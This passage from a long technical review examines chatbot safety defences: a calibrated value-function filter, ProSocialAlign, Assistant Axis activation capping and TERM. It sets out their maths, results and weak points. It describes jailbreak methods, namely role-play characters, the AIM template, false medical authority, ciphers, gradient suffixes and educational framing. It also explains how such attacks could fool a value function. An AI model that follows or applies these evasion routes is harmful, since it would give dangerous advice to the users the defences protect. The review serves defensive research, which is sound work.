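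This guarantees that, on average, the filter alters a safe reply with probability at most α. The guarantee holds however bad the value function is, because a bad one results in a low cut-off and little filtering. It assumes that the safe replies met in use are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set, so it no longer holds if an operator calibrates on one kind of question and users ask another.

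If the value function were exact, a bound would follow from the cut-off without calibration. Let p be the chance that the unguided chatbot answers a given prompt safely, and consider the quantity

> S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

V equals p before the reply begins, so S starts at 1. Among replies that end safely, its expected value at the next token always equals its current value. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that such a quantity has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching the level L. V can fall below c only if S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the chance of an unnecessary intervention on that prompt is at most

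> c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives about 11%. In the emergency example, the attack has reduced p to 0.34, and the formula gives 194%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The bound is useful only for prompts that the chatbot already handles well.

Neither result limits the number of harmful replies that get through. Einbinder and colleagues do prove that, if at least one word passes at every step, a filter with an exact value function never lowers the chance of a safe reply on any prompt and keeps that chance at c or above throughout. The proof does not carry over to a learned estimate, which any real system has to use.

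### Tests on openly harmful questions

The researchers ran experiments on three open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B) with prompts from three public safety-research datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). The prompts shown in the paper ask openly for something harmful, such as tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The paper reports no tests with disguised attacks, such as role play, false authority or supplied openings for the reply. Its results therefore measure how well the filter handles harmful questions and don't establish how well it resists prompt attacks.

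Without guidance, 84% of replies were safe on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails. The table gives results for the filter with up to 40 draws per token. "Unchanged" is the share of replies identical to the unguided model's.

| α | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
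| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At α = 0.45, the filter reduced unsafe replies on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, but this setting allowed it to alter almost half of the safe replies, and it changed more than half of all replies. At the stricter setting of α = 0.05, it still altered about 17% of replies. Safe replies should account for only about 4 of those 17 points (5% of the 84% that were already safe), so most of the altered replies would have been unsafe. Yet the share of safe replies did not rise, apparently because a low cut-off tends to replace a very risky word with one that is only slightly less risky.

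Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three other guidance methods, all using the same value function. Controlled decoding reweights a sample of candidate words with the exponential rule. CARDS is designed to sample from the same distribution by accepting or rejecting candidates at random, with higher-valued candidates more likely to be accepted. ARGS adds a multiple of each word's value to its probability and picks the word with the highest total.

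The filter's replies stayed much closer to the original model's than those of the other methods, which altered every reply. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did and sometimes better, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its main benefit is therefore leaving more replies unchanged rather than preventing more harm. Even a harmless change of wording counts as an alteration, so an altered reply isn't necessarily worse.

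The judge scoring helpfulness was told to count a reply as helpful if it did what the user wanted, even if the user wanted help with a crime, and to count refusals and safer alternatives as unhelpful. A successful defence therefore lowers the helpfulness score on harmful questions. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged safety in these tests and had also labelled the replies used to train the value function. If it consistently labels some kind of harm as safe, the value function will learn the same error, and the test results will not reveal it. The researchers checked 280 of its labels by hand and agreed with 256 (91.4%), after revising its instructions to improve agreement.

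Dangerous medical advice could be one such blind spot. The judge's instructions list violence, self-harm, crime, insults and guidance that enables harm, but not bad medical advice. They also tell the judge to assess only the reply, not the user's question. A value function trained on the judge's labels might therefore give "Stay at home and rest" a high score even without an attack.

Stronger filtering slowed generation because the program rejected more words and had to draw replacements. On HH-RLHF, the speed fell from 69 tokens per second at α = 0.05 to 45 at α = 0.85. The other methods ran at broadly similar speeds. Operators also need a set of safe replies for calibration and a new value function for each chatbot, since the function takes that chatbot's activations as input.

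### Safe replies that became unsafe

The researchers show six pairs of replies, one from the unguided model and one filtered. In three pairs, the filter turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. In the other three, which answered questions about an improvised weapon, drug equipment and emotional manipulation, only the filtered reply was unsafe.

In all three failures, the reply began by condemning the request or stressing that it was harmful or illegal. The filter later replaced a word, and the reply then said it would give the information for education or prevention and started to describe the harmful thing.

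Einbinder and colleagues chose these examples partly to illustrate where the method needs improvement, so the examples do not indicate how often such failures happen. They do show that replacing a word can make a reply worse. This may happen because the value function scores disclaimers too highly, since many safe replies in its training data contain them. The paper does not test this explanation, but if it is correct, an attacker could exploit it by asking for an answer with an educational framing.

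### When the attack also misleads the value function

A value function protects users only if it still gives dangerous replies low values when the conversation has misled the chatbot. Suppose a patient with chest pain claims that a doctor recommended staying at home, and this raises the estimated value of "Stay" from 0.10 to 0.55. All three words now pass the filter, and "Stay" returns to its original probability of 0.70. Reweighting at a strength of 3 would still reduce it to 0.44. Errors in the estimated value don't affect the filter unless they cross the cut-off, but one that does removes the protection completely. A larger error could strengthen the attack under either method, in the filter's case by removing "Call".

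Such errors are to be expected because Einbinder's value function reads the activations of the same model that the attack is meant to sway, and its training prompts were dataset questions, not attacks designed to mislead it. A separate scorer that reads only the reply would avoid the attacker's text, but judging emergency advice requires reading the whole conversation, including that text.

The value function also makes mistakes without an attacker. It recognised 70% of the unsafe replies on HH-RLHF and 53% on BeaverTails when its scores were averaged over the first quarter of a reply, with a cut-off of 0.5. Its estimates differed from the observed rates of safe replies by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The calibration procedure corrects for such errors when it limits unnecessary interventions, but it cannot catch the harmful replies that the value function misses.

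Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of errors by adding random noise to the estimates at every step. On HH-RLHF, the filter's share of safe replies was 93.5% without noise and 94.5% at the highest noise level. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its share fell from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding's stayed at 79.5%. The filter produced more safe replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, which the researchers present as evidence that it is more robust. But it was already ahead on all three datasets without noise, partly because they ran controlled decoding at its weakest setting to match the two methods' safety targets.

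Random noise is also a poor model of an attacker, because it raises some scores and lowers others, whereas a successful attack would consistently raise the scores of harmful words. The same paper simulates both kinds of error with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. In one case, most of the probability lay on risky tokens and the errors were no larger than 0.2. With random errors, 20% of the tokens the filter picked had a true value below the cut-off, compared with 71% when the errors were chosen to push every value towards or across the cut-off. The filter still chose safer tokens on average than reweighting did, which supports the claim that it is more robust than reweighting, but the simulation does not show that it is robust enough to resist an attack.

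DeAL shows what happens when the score favours the wrong replies. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, the share of harmless replies on HarmfulQ fell from 43% to 20%, well below the undefended rate. With the same reward, a safety-trained model gave harmful answers to all four questions they tried. The researchers chose this reward themselves. An attacker would have to produce the same effect through the prompt, which is harder, and no known study has tried this on a value function.

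Some evidence points the other way. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on a model's activations detected nearly all harmful continuations, even when the model had largely stopped refusing. A model can therefore be led into writing harmful text while its activations still indicate that the text is harmful. In their experiments, though, the harmful text was already in the reply, whereas a value function has to detect the danger earlier, when the reply may be a single word.

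*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes Immune, a defence by Ghosal and colleagues that adds a safety reward to the logarithm of each token's probability, which is another form of the exponential rule. According to the paper, Immune makes jailbreaks succeed much less often with a modest loss of usefulness, so a scorer can evidently withstand at least some prompts that sway the chatbot. The paper's own version of Immune uses GPT-4o to score the partial replies. Because this separate model does not share the chatbot's activations, an attacker would have to mislead both models with the same text. However, the operator has to pay for a second large model to read the reply as it forms.

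## Steering toward considerate answers: ProSocialAlign

A value function that predicts only whether a reply will be safe does not reward usefulness. If someone with chest pain asks what to do, "I can't help with medical questions" and "Call an ambulance now" could both score as safe, though only the second tells the person to get help. ProSocialAlign, a method published in December 2025, aims for replies that are supportive as well as harmless. Its developers argue that refusal alone may alienate people in distress, while simple compliance can put them in more danger.

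Work on steering chatbots toward considerate answers predates ProSocialAlign. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) found that most dialogue systems either ignored unsafe messages or passively agreed with them. It introduced a set of training conversations in which the replies follow social norms instead. Refusals still count as successes for many defences. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a decoding method that raised refusals on AdvBench from 38.1% to 91.5%, averaged over five pairs of models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 5.6% to 40.0%.

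### Five qualities, with safety first

ProSocialAlign scores a reply on empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness and non-judgemental tone, and weights the five scores according to the kind of question. To set the weights for their tests, the developers had GPT-4o propose three sets for each question, asked three annotators to choose among them, and averaged the chosen sets within each category. For sensitive medical topics, the resulting weights were 0.30 for truthfulness, 0.24 for non-judgemental tone, 0.19 for sensitivity, 0.14 for empathy and 0.13 for helpfulness.

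The developers did not test emergency questions. The table below applies their medical weights to five possible replies to the person with chest pain. The scores are invented for illustration, and every reply gets the maximum score for non-judgemental tone.

| Reply | Empathy | Sensitivity | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
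| "Call an ambulance now" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Sympathy without advice to call | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Sympathy and advice to call | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Sympathy and advice to stay at home | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

The dangerous reply in the last row scores higher than a refusal because its warmth makes up for its bad advice. To prevent this, the developers put the aims in lexicographic order, which means the method first discards every harmful reply, however kind, and then looks for the highest total among the rest. Here it would drop the last row and choose the fourth.

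If the chatbot had not generated the fourth reply, the rule would choose sympathy without advice over the blunt instruction to call an ambulance. Helpfulness carries only 13% of the weight, so leaving out the one necessary sentence lowers a reply's score only slightly. The lexicographic order prevents this choice only if the safety rule counts the omission as a harm.

Huang, Wang and Zhang use a similar order in their Self-Priority Alignment method, where helpfulness counts only once a reply has met a threshold for trustworthiness. They train the model to follow this order by fine-tuning it on ranked pairs of replies. ProSocialAlign tries to get the same effect by editing the model's weights and then guiding the model as it generates each reply.

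### Subtracting a harm vector

For the first stage, the developers train a copy of the chatbot on harmful text. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the harm vector, and subtracting it moves the original in the opposite direction:

> edited weights = original weights − s × (harmful copy's weights − original weights)

Here s sets the strength of the subtraction. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the harmful copy, subtracting the full difference gives 0.42. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) had already used this technique. It trained the copy on a small set of harmful questions and answers, subtracted the difference, and then changed the model's activations. The subtraction works well only to the extent that the copy differs from the original just in its tendency to produce harmful answers.

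ProSocialAlign's first stage edits the model's weights, so only the second stage is decoding-time guidance in the sense used here. The developers describe the base model as frozen because they never retrain it, but the edited model is the one that answers users. Unlike the guidance, the edit remains in any copy of that model.

The edit also doesn't enforce the lexicographic rule. It makes some replies less likely, but no step detects and discards harmful ones. "Lexicographic" therefore describes the goal and the order of the two stages, but doesn't guarantee that the second stage can produce only safe replies.

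### Guiding each token by five rewards

The second stage uses an autoregressive reward model, a language model trained to give higher probabilities to tokens that suit the preferred kind of reply. Like the chatbot, it gives a probability to each possible next token. This guidance usually applies the exponential rule from earlier, with the logarithm of the reward model's probability as the score. At a strength of 1, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each token and rescaling the results.

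An earlier method, GenARM, trained a separate reward model for each quality and combined their outputs. Five qualities would require running five extra models at every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a single model that takes the weight given to each quality as an input, and ProSocialAlign builds on this design.

The developers trained their reward model on 23,500 prompts, each with two replies meant to be safe. For each quality, an automatic scorer picked the better reply. The reward model therefore mostly learns which of two safe replies is kinder or more honest, and the method relies largely on the harm vector to remove harmful replies.

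Training one model on several aims can make it worse at each of them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained on both did not consistently come close to the single-purpose ones, which suggests that the two aims interfered with each other.

ProSocialAlign handles such conflicts by adjusting gradients, the directions in which each aim would change the reward model's weights. The settings name the rule as PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning that a step towards one aim is a step away from the other. PCGrad then removes the conflicting part:

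> adjusted g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / g₂ · g₂) × g₂

Suppose the empathy gradient would change two of the model's weights by (2, 0) and the truthfulness gradient would change them by (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which improves empathy but not truthfulness. PCGrad changes the empathy gradient to (1, 1) and the truthfulness gradient to (0, 1). Their average is then (0.5, 1), which improves empathy by the same amount and also improves truthfulness. PCGrad resolves conflicts only within a training step, so it cannot help when the best reply for one quality is worse for another.

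### Five test sets without prompt attacks

The developers tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, using five sets of prompts. They report "attack success rates", but the sets consist of plain questions:

- HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and the results cover ten of them.
- NicheHazardQA has 388 unethical questions. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024) used them to study whether editing a model's stored knowledge made it less safe.
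- PKU-SafeRLHF supplied 350 prompts, mostly open requests for something harmful. The reward model's training prompts include 20,000 from the same collection, though none of the test prompts.
- HarmEval has about 550 questions in 11 categories, which Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, describes as a test of models' harmfulness. ProSocialAlign's developers call the prompts "adversarial/harmful", but *SafeInfer* (2024), which introduced the set, lists it under "Simple Prompt", along with HEx-PHI and NicheHazardQA.
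- ProsocialBench, the developers' own set, has 1,400 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, harassment and medical topics. They appear to be plain harmful or sensitive questions.

The table shows how often each version gave a harmful reply. "Prompt" is the original model with the five weights written into its prompt, "vector" is the first stage alone, and "both" is the full method.

| Test set | Llama-3: prompt | Vector | Both | Mistral: prompt | Vector | Both |
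|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 50% | 39% | 31% |
| NicheHazardQA | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| HarmEval | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 28% | 15% | 6% |
| ProsocialBench | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 19% | 17% | 8% |

The developers describe the full method's rate on Llama-3 as zero, although their table lists a 3% rate for HEx-PHI's political campaigning category. Llama-3 hardly ever answered these questions harmfully even with the prompt alone, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works. The harm vector by itself gave slightly higher rates than the prompt on four of the five sets, a difference of only a few replies.

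Mistral is the more useful test because it had more room to improve. Both stages together cut its harmful replies by 38% to 79%, depending on the prompt set, and did better than the vector alone on all five sets. A version with the reward model but no harm vector still gave harmful replies to more than 40% of HEx-PHI's prompts and to 10% to 20% of the prompts in the other sets. That version's reward model was also trained on the sum of the five aims, without PCGrad, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vector from that of PCGrad.

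The averages hide weak results in some categories. On HEx-PHI, the full method still gave harmful replies to 53% of prompts about malware and 53% of those about economic harm. On PKU-SafeRLHF's self-harm prompts, the rate was 20% with the prompt, 30% with the vector and 20% with both, so the full method did no better than the prompt alone in a category where a considerate reply matters most. The samples are small, and all the Mistral rates for this set are consistent with 30 prompts per category, although the paper gives 50.

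Results can also look much better on plain questions than on reworded ones. *SafeInfer* includes TechHazardQA, a set of questions about technology, in both plain form and with an instruction-style prompt. An edited model gave harmful answers to 46% of the plain questions and 88% of those with the instruction-style prompt. With SafeInfer's decoding defence, the rates were 6% and 24%. ProSocialAlign might show a similar gap, but its developers did not test reworded questions.

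### Who scored the empathy

The main measure of considerate replies is the weighted total from the chest-pain example, averaged over a test set. On ProsocialBench, the full method scored 0.829 with Llama-3 and 0.724 with Mistral, compared with 0.693 and 0.625 for the prompt alone.

The same models that picked the better replies for training also produced these scores. HelpingAI2-9B scored empathy and sensitivity, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored truthfulness and tone, and a reward model from PKU scored helpfulness. The guidance was therefore trained on these models' preferences, and a higher score from them doesn't mean that a person would find the reply kinder. For instance, if HelpingAI2 scores stock phrases of concern too highly, the method will produce more of them and score better.

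The scoring instructions also cause problems for medical advice. The helpfulness scorer has to ignore safety concerns. The truthfulness scorer checks whether a reply explains its limits, admits uncertainty, corrects false beliefs and avoids misleading claims, but it has no medical reference to compare the reply with. In the invented table, the advice to stay at home has a truthfulness score of 0.2. If the scorer missed the error and gave it 0.8, its total would rise from 0.66 to 0.84, above the 0.77 for "Call an ambulance now".

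As a second check, GPT-4o compared the method's replies with the original model's. It preferred the full method more often than the partial versions, by more than 20 percentage points. But GPT-4o had also proposed the weights, and its instructions labelled one answer "base" and the other "generated", which could have biased its choice.

The best evidence is a human evaluation in which five crowdworkers compared three unlabelled replies, in random order, to each of 100 ProsocialBench questions and chose the one that best showed the five qualities. The full method won 87 times, the version without the harm vector 10 times and the prompt 3 times. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The study supports the claim that the method makes replies more considerate, but it doesn't establish that the advice was correct. Length may also have helped, because in two of the paper's three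 sample comparisons the full method gave ten numbered suggestions while the first stage alone gave three or four.

One of those samples also shows a risk of answering instead of refusing. A user asked how to harass an LGBTQ+ person while seeming to care about them. The first stage alone firmly refused. The full method condemned harassment, but then explained why some harmful actions might look caring and gave general advice on supporting people.

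Some of the comparisons with other methods are unreliable. The developers claim that their method has the best weighted total on all five sets, but on Mistral a variant that combined the gradients by principal component analysis instead of PCGrad scored higher on three of them. The Mistral scores for the Safety Arithmetic baseline are exactly 0.010 above those of the version without the harm vector in all 24 categories of NicheHazardQA, PKU-SafeRLHF and HarmEval. Two separate methods are unlikely to differ by the same amount 24 times, so at least one of these columns is probably wrong. The paper refers to an appendix for the definition of the harmful-reply rates, but that appendix gives only the results and doesn't identify the judge.

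ProSocialAlign reports almost no loss of general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, Llama-3 scored 68.3% with the method and 68.4% with the prompt alone. The paper does not measure over-refusal on a set like XSTest. A method designed to avoid bare refusals might do well there, but it could also lecture people who ask innocent questions.

The tests did not let an attacker see a blocked reply and try again. The reward model receives the same conversation as the chatbot, and the listed settings build it from the same version of Mistral that the developers tested. A false claim that a doctor recommended rest, which worked on MedGemma, could therefore mislead both models. The weights could be another weak point. Each test question came with its category, but a real service would have to infer from the user's words whether a request was a medical question or, say, a piece of fiction.

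## Holding a model to its assistant character: the Assistant Axis

SafeDecoding, value filtering and ProSocialAlign's reward model all adjust word probabilities after the chatbot has computed them. Activation steering intervenes earlier, in the computation that produces those probabilities. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add an update to it. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for each possible next token. Changing the activation partway through the stack can therefore change the probability of every word, without anyone choosing which words to favour.

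The usual way to steer is to add a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Basu's team did this with a direction meant to make Qwen notice medical hazards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction with a more general meaning. A model first learns to continue text by every kind of speaker, and later training teaches it to answer as one of them, a helpful AI assistant. In a role-play attack, the attacker asks it to answer as someone else. If a single direction separates the assistant from the other characters, a program can measure how far the model has moved from its usual character and pull it back.

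### Finding the direction

The researchers worked with the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 characters, ranging from consultants and teenagers to ghosts and swarms. They combined each character's five system prompts with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies per character. They discarded the replies in which, according to a judge model, the chatbot had not taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over each character's remaining replies to get one point per character, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.

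The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages, calculated separately at each layer:

> Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other characters

Any two groups of replies will differ somewhat, so Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They included only the characters, not the default assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant fell very close to the consultants' end. At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, where 1 would mean identical directions. The characters therefore seem to differ inside the models mainly in how far they are from the assistant.

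The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers added it to two models without that training, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often claimed a religious purpose.

### Adding to the direction, and setting a floor

Subtracting the axis from the activations made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. With some steering away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. Adding the axis had the opposite effect and reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks.

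Simple addition pushes every reply by the same amount, including those that already sound like the assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which corrects an activation only if it falls below a set level:

> new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along the axis. The program computes this component by multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding up the results. Capping sets a lower limit, τ, on the component. If the component is at or above τ, the min term is 0 and h doesn't change. Otherwise, the program adds just enough of v to raise the component to τ.

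In an invented example, suppose activations have only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 4. An ordinary reply has the activation (3, 4). Its component along v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is above τ, so capping leaves it unchanged. A reply in the voice of a criminal has the activation (5, −1). Its component along v is 5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below τ, so capping adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and produces (6.08, 0.44).

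| Reply | Component along the axis | After adding 1.8 to every reply | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Criminal character | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both methods correct the criminal's reply equally, but only capping leaves the ordinary reply unchanged. Neither changes the part of the activation at right angles to the axis, so the model should keep much of what it has computed about the question's subject.

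To choose τ, the researchers measured the component in 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and others from models playing roles or displaying assigned traits. They tried four levels and chose the 25th percentile, which was close to the default assistant's average. If ordinary replies spread fairly evenly around that average, about half would fall below the floor. Unlike in the invented example, capping would then make many small corrections even when nobody is attacking.

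Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 layers in Qwen (46 to 53) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71) at every token.

### Eleven hundred attacks with a harmful character

The attacks came from a collection that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. Each one assigns the model a character likely to help with harm, such as a hacker or a trafficker, and asks that character a question. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of character and question from 44 categories of harm. The questions alone produced harmful replies in 0.5% to 4.5% of cases, depending on the model. Adding the characters raised the rate to between 65.3% and 88.5%.

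Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The researchers tested Gemma only with simple addition, not capping. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful. This estimate may be optimistic, because the researchers compared many combinations of layers and floors on attacks from this collection and reported the best. They checked the chosen settings on a few conversations, but not on a new set of attacks.

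The judge was stricter than the phrase-matching one used for SafeDecoding. It was instructed to ignore disclaimers and superficial refusals, and to consider whether a person could use the information. On 200 replies, it agreed with a human evaluator 91.6% of the time.

The researchers also tested general ability in instruction following, knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. At the chosen settings, capping did not lower scores overall, and some settings raised them slightly. None of these tests includes harmless questions that sound alarming, so the over-refusal rate is unknown. Under simple addition, refusals rose slightly in some models, but more often the model answered harmlessly. When Llama was asked, in the role of an eco-extremist, how to disrupt a polluting business, it suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

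A character attack can wear off over a longer conversation. In one example, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider trading, and Qwen's component along the axis dropped as it began answering unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and answering them moved Qwen back into its normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but from the start it refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives.

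### Drift without an attack

A chatbot can also leave its usual character when nobody has asked it to. Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code. They moved well away from it in discussions of AI consciousness and, to varying degrees, in conversations that resembled therapy. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

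In a statistical model, the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models close to the assistant character, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself moved them away. The paper does not test messages that combine a practical question with an emotional disclosure, as a frightened patient's might.

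To test whether distance from the assistant matters for safety, the researchers opened conversations in 2,750 ways, using all 275 characters, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. Openings that moved the model further from the assistant led to harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, and models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave them. Position on the axis therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings in how often answers were harmful. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

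In one case study, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without capping, but with capping it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, a user said their family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. The capped version responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the user's beliefs.

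These cases are only weak evidence for capping because there are just a handful of them, and the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. Real users would have responded to the gentler replies and might have taken the conversation in a different direction. The researchers do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to help someone at risk.

### Attacks that leave the assistant in character

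Capping should work best when an attack succeeds by changing the model's character. Lu and colleagues did not test it against ciphers, requests disguised as programming tasks, or suffixes found by gradient search. Some of these attacks may also move the model along the axis, but a cipher could hide the request while the model stays in character.

False authority is a particular concern for medical advice. MedGemma's deference to a claimed doctor was polite and supportive, as a helpful assistant might be with most patients. Capping does nothing if the component along the axis stays above the floor during such a reply. Pushing the model further towards the assistant character could even make the problem worse if agreeableness is part of that character. In the models without assistant training, adding the axis increased descriptions such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful".

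Some sample replies in the paper lost the criminal's voice but kept part of the harmful content. Qwen, under simple addition, answered a question about human trafficking in the tone of a recruitment guide, but still listed channels for finding "potential targets" and mentioned identifying vulnerable people. Llama, asked how a scientist could get the results he wanted, no longer boasted about manipulating data but still offered to design an experiment that would confirm the hypothesis. The axis measures who seems to be speaking, which is only partly related to what the reply would help someone do.

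Capping might also impair legitimate role play. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, so capping would also affect a model playing a novelist's villain or a historical figure in a lesson. Qwen remained an information broker under capping, which suggests that some role play survives. However, the capability tests include no fiction, and a crime writer would have little use for a character who offers legal alternatives to every crime. An operator could lower the floor for such users, but this would remove some protection against attacks that resemble legitimate role play.

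Like most guidance, capping requires access to the model's internals, and developers must find the axis and choose the layers and floor separately for each model. Two of the three tested models had no reasoning training, and the third, Qwen, was tested with reasoning switched off. The researchers acknowledge that none of the three was a frontier model and that some aspects of the assistant's character may not lie along a single line.

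### Steering without a chosen direction

The activation method in *TERM* monitors how widely the model spreads its attention and changes one layer's updates accordingly. It doesn't define an assistant, a refusal or any other target in advance.

Attention is the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, the model gives the earlier ones weights that add up to 1. The method measures how evenly it spreads them:

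> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Here p₁ to p_K are the weights on K earlier tokens. H, called attention entropy, is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one token has all the weight. With four tokens, for example, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. Attention entropy is a kind of uncertainty about where to look in the text, which differs from uncertainty about which word to write next.

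The program first measures H while the model reads the end of the prompt. During the reply, it measures H again over the most recent tokens and subtracts the prompt's value and a small margin. It scales the difference by the typical size of recent differences, then converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which is high when attention has become clearly more spread out. A running average of these numbers gives the control signal C. Finally, the program multiplies the layer's update by

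> ω = 1 − β × C, but never less than −1

When C is 0, the layer works normally. With β = 9, the main setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the layer's update falls to zero when C reaches about 0.11 and is fully reversed at about 0.22. Each new step counts for half of the running average, so one strong signal can raise C from 0 to nearly 0.5. At these settings, the mechanism works more like a switch that reverses the layer's contribution than like the damping the paper describes.

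Reversal also makes the method effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that could shrink the update but not reverse it blocked 41.7% of attacks, compared with 38.1% with no defence and 97.0% with the full method. Without the comparison to the prompt, the defence still blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless requests.

### Seven attacks, one of them a character

The main tests used seven kinds of attack, including ciphers, translated requests, nested stories and suffixes found by gradient search. Another of the seven, AIM, assigns the model an amoral character. The harmless requests came from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. GPT-4o judged the replies. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

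| Model | Attack success, average of seven | Attack success, AIM | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% → 3.0% | 43% → 11% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6% → 1.6% | 8% → 0% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% → 10.7% | 94% → 17% | 13.7% → 6.8% |

On average, the method blocked more attacks than seven other guidance methods and refused fewer harmless requests. It was least effective against AIM on Llama and Gemma, and four of the other methods blocked every AIM attempt on Llama. Llama ran at 94.3% of its normal speed with the method. School mathematics scores fell by 2.7 percentage points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen but hardly changed on Gemma, and no model's knowledge score fell by as much as one point.

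These results can't show whether the method handles harmful characters better than capping does. *TERM* also tests Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Lu's team used. Without any defence, that model resisted 99% of the AIM attacks, whereas the characters in Lu's tests made it give harmful replies at least 65% of the time. AIM is a single well-known template, so a model's success against it poorly predicts how it will handle hundreds of less familiar characters.

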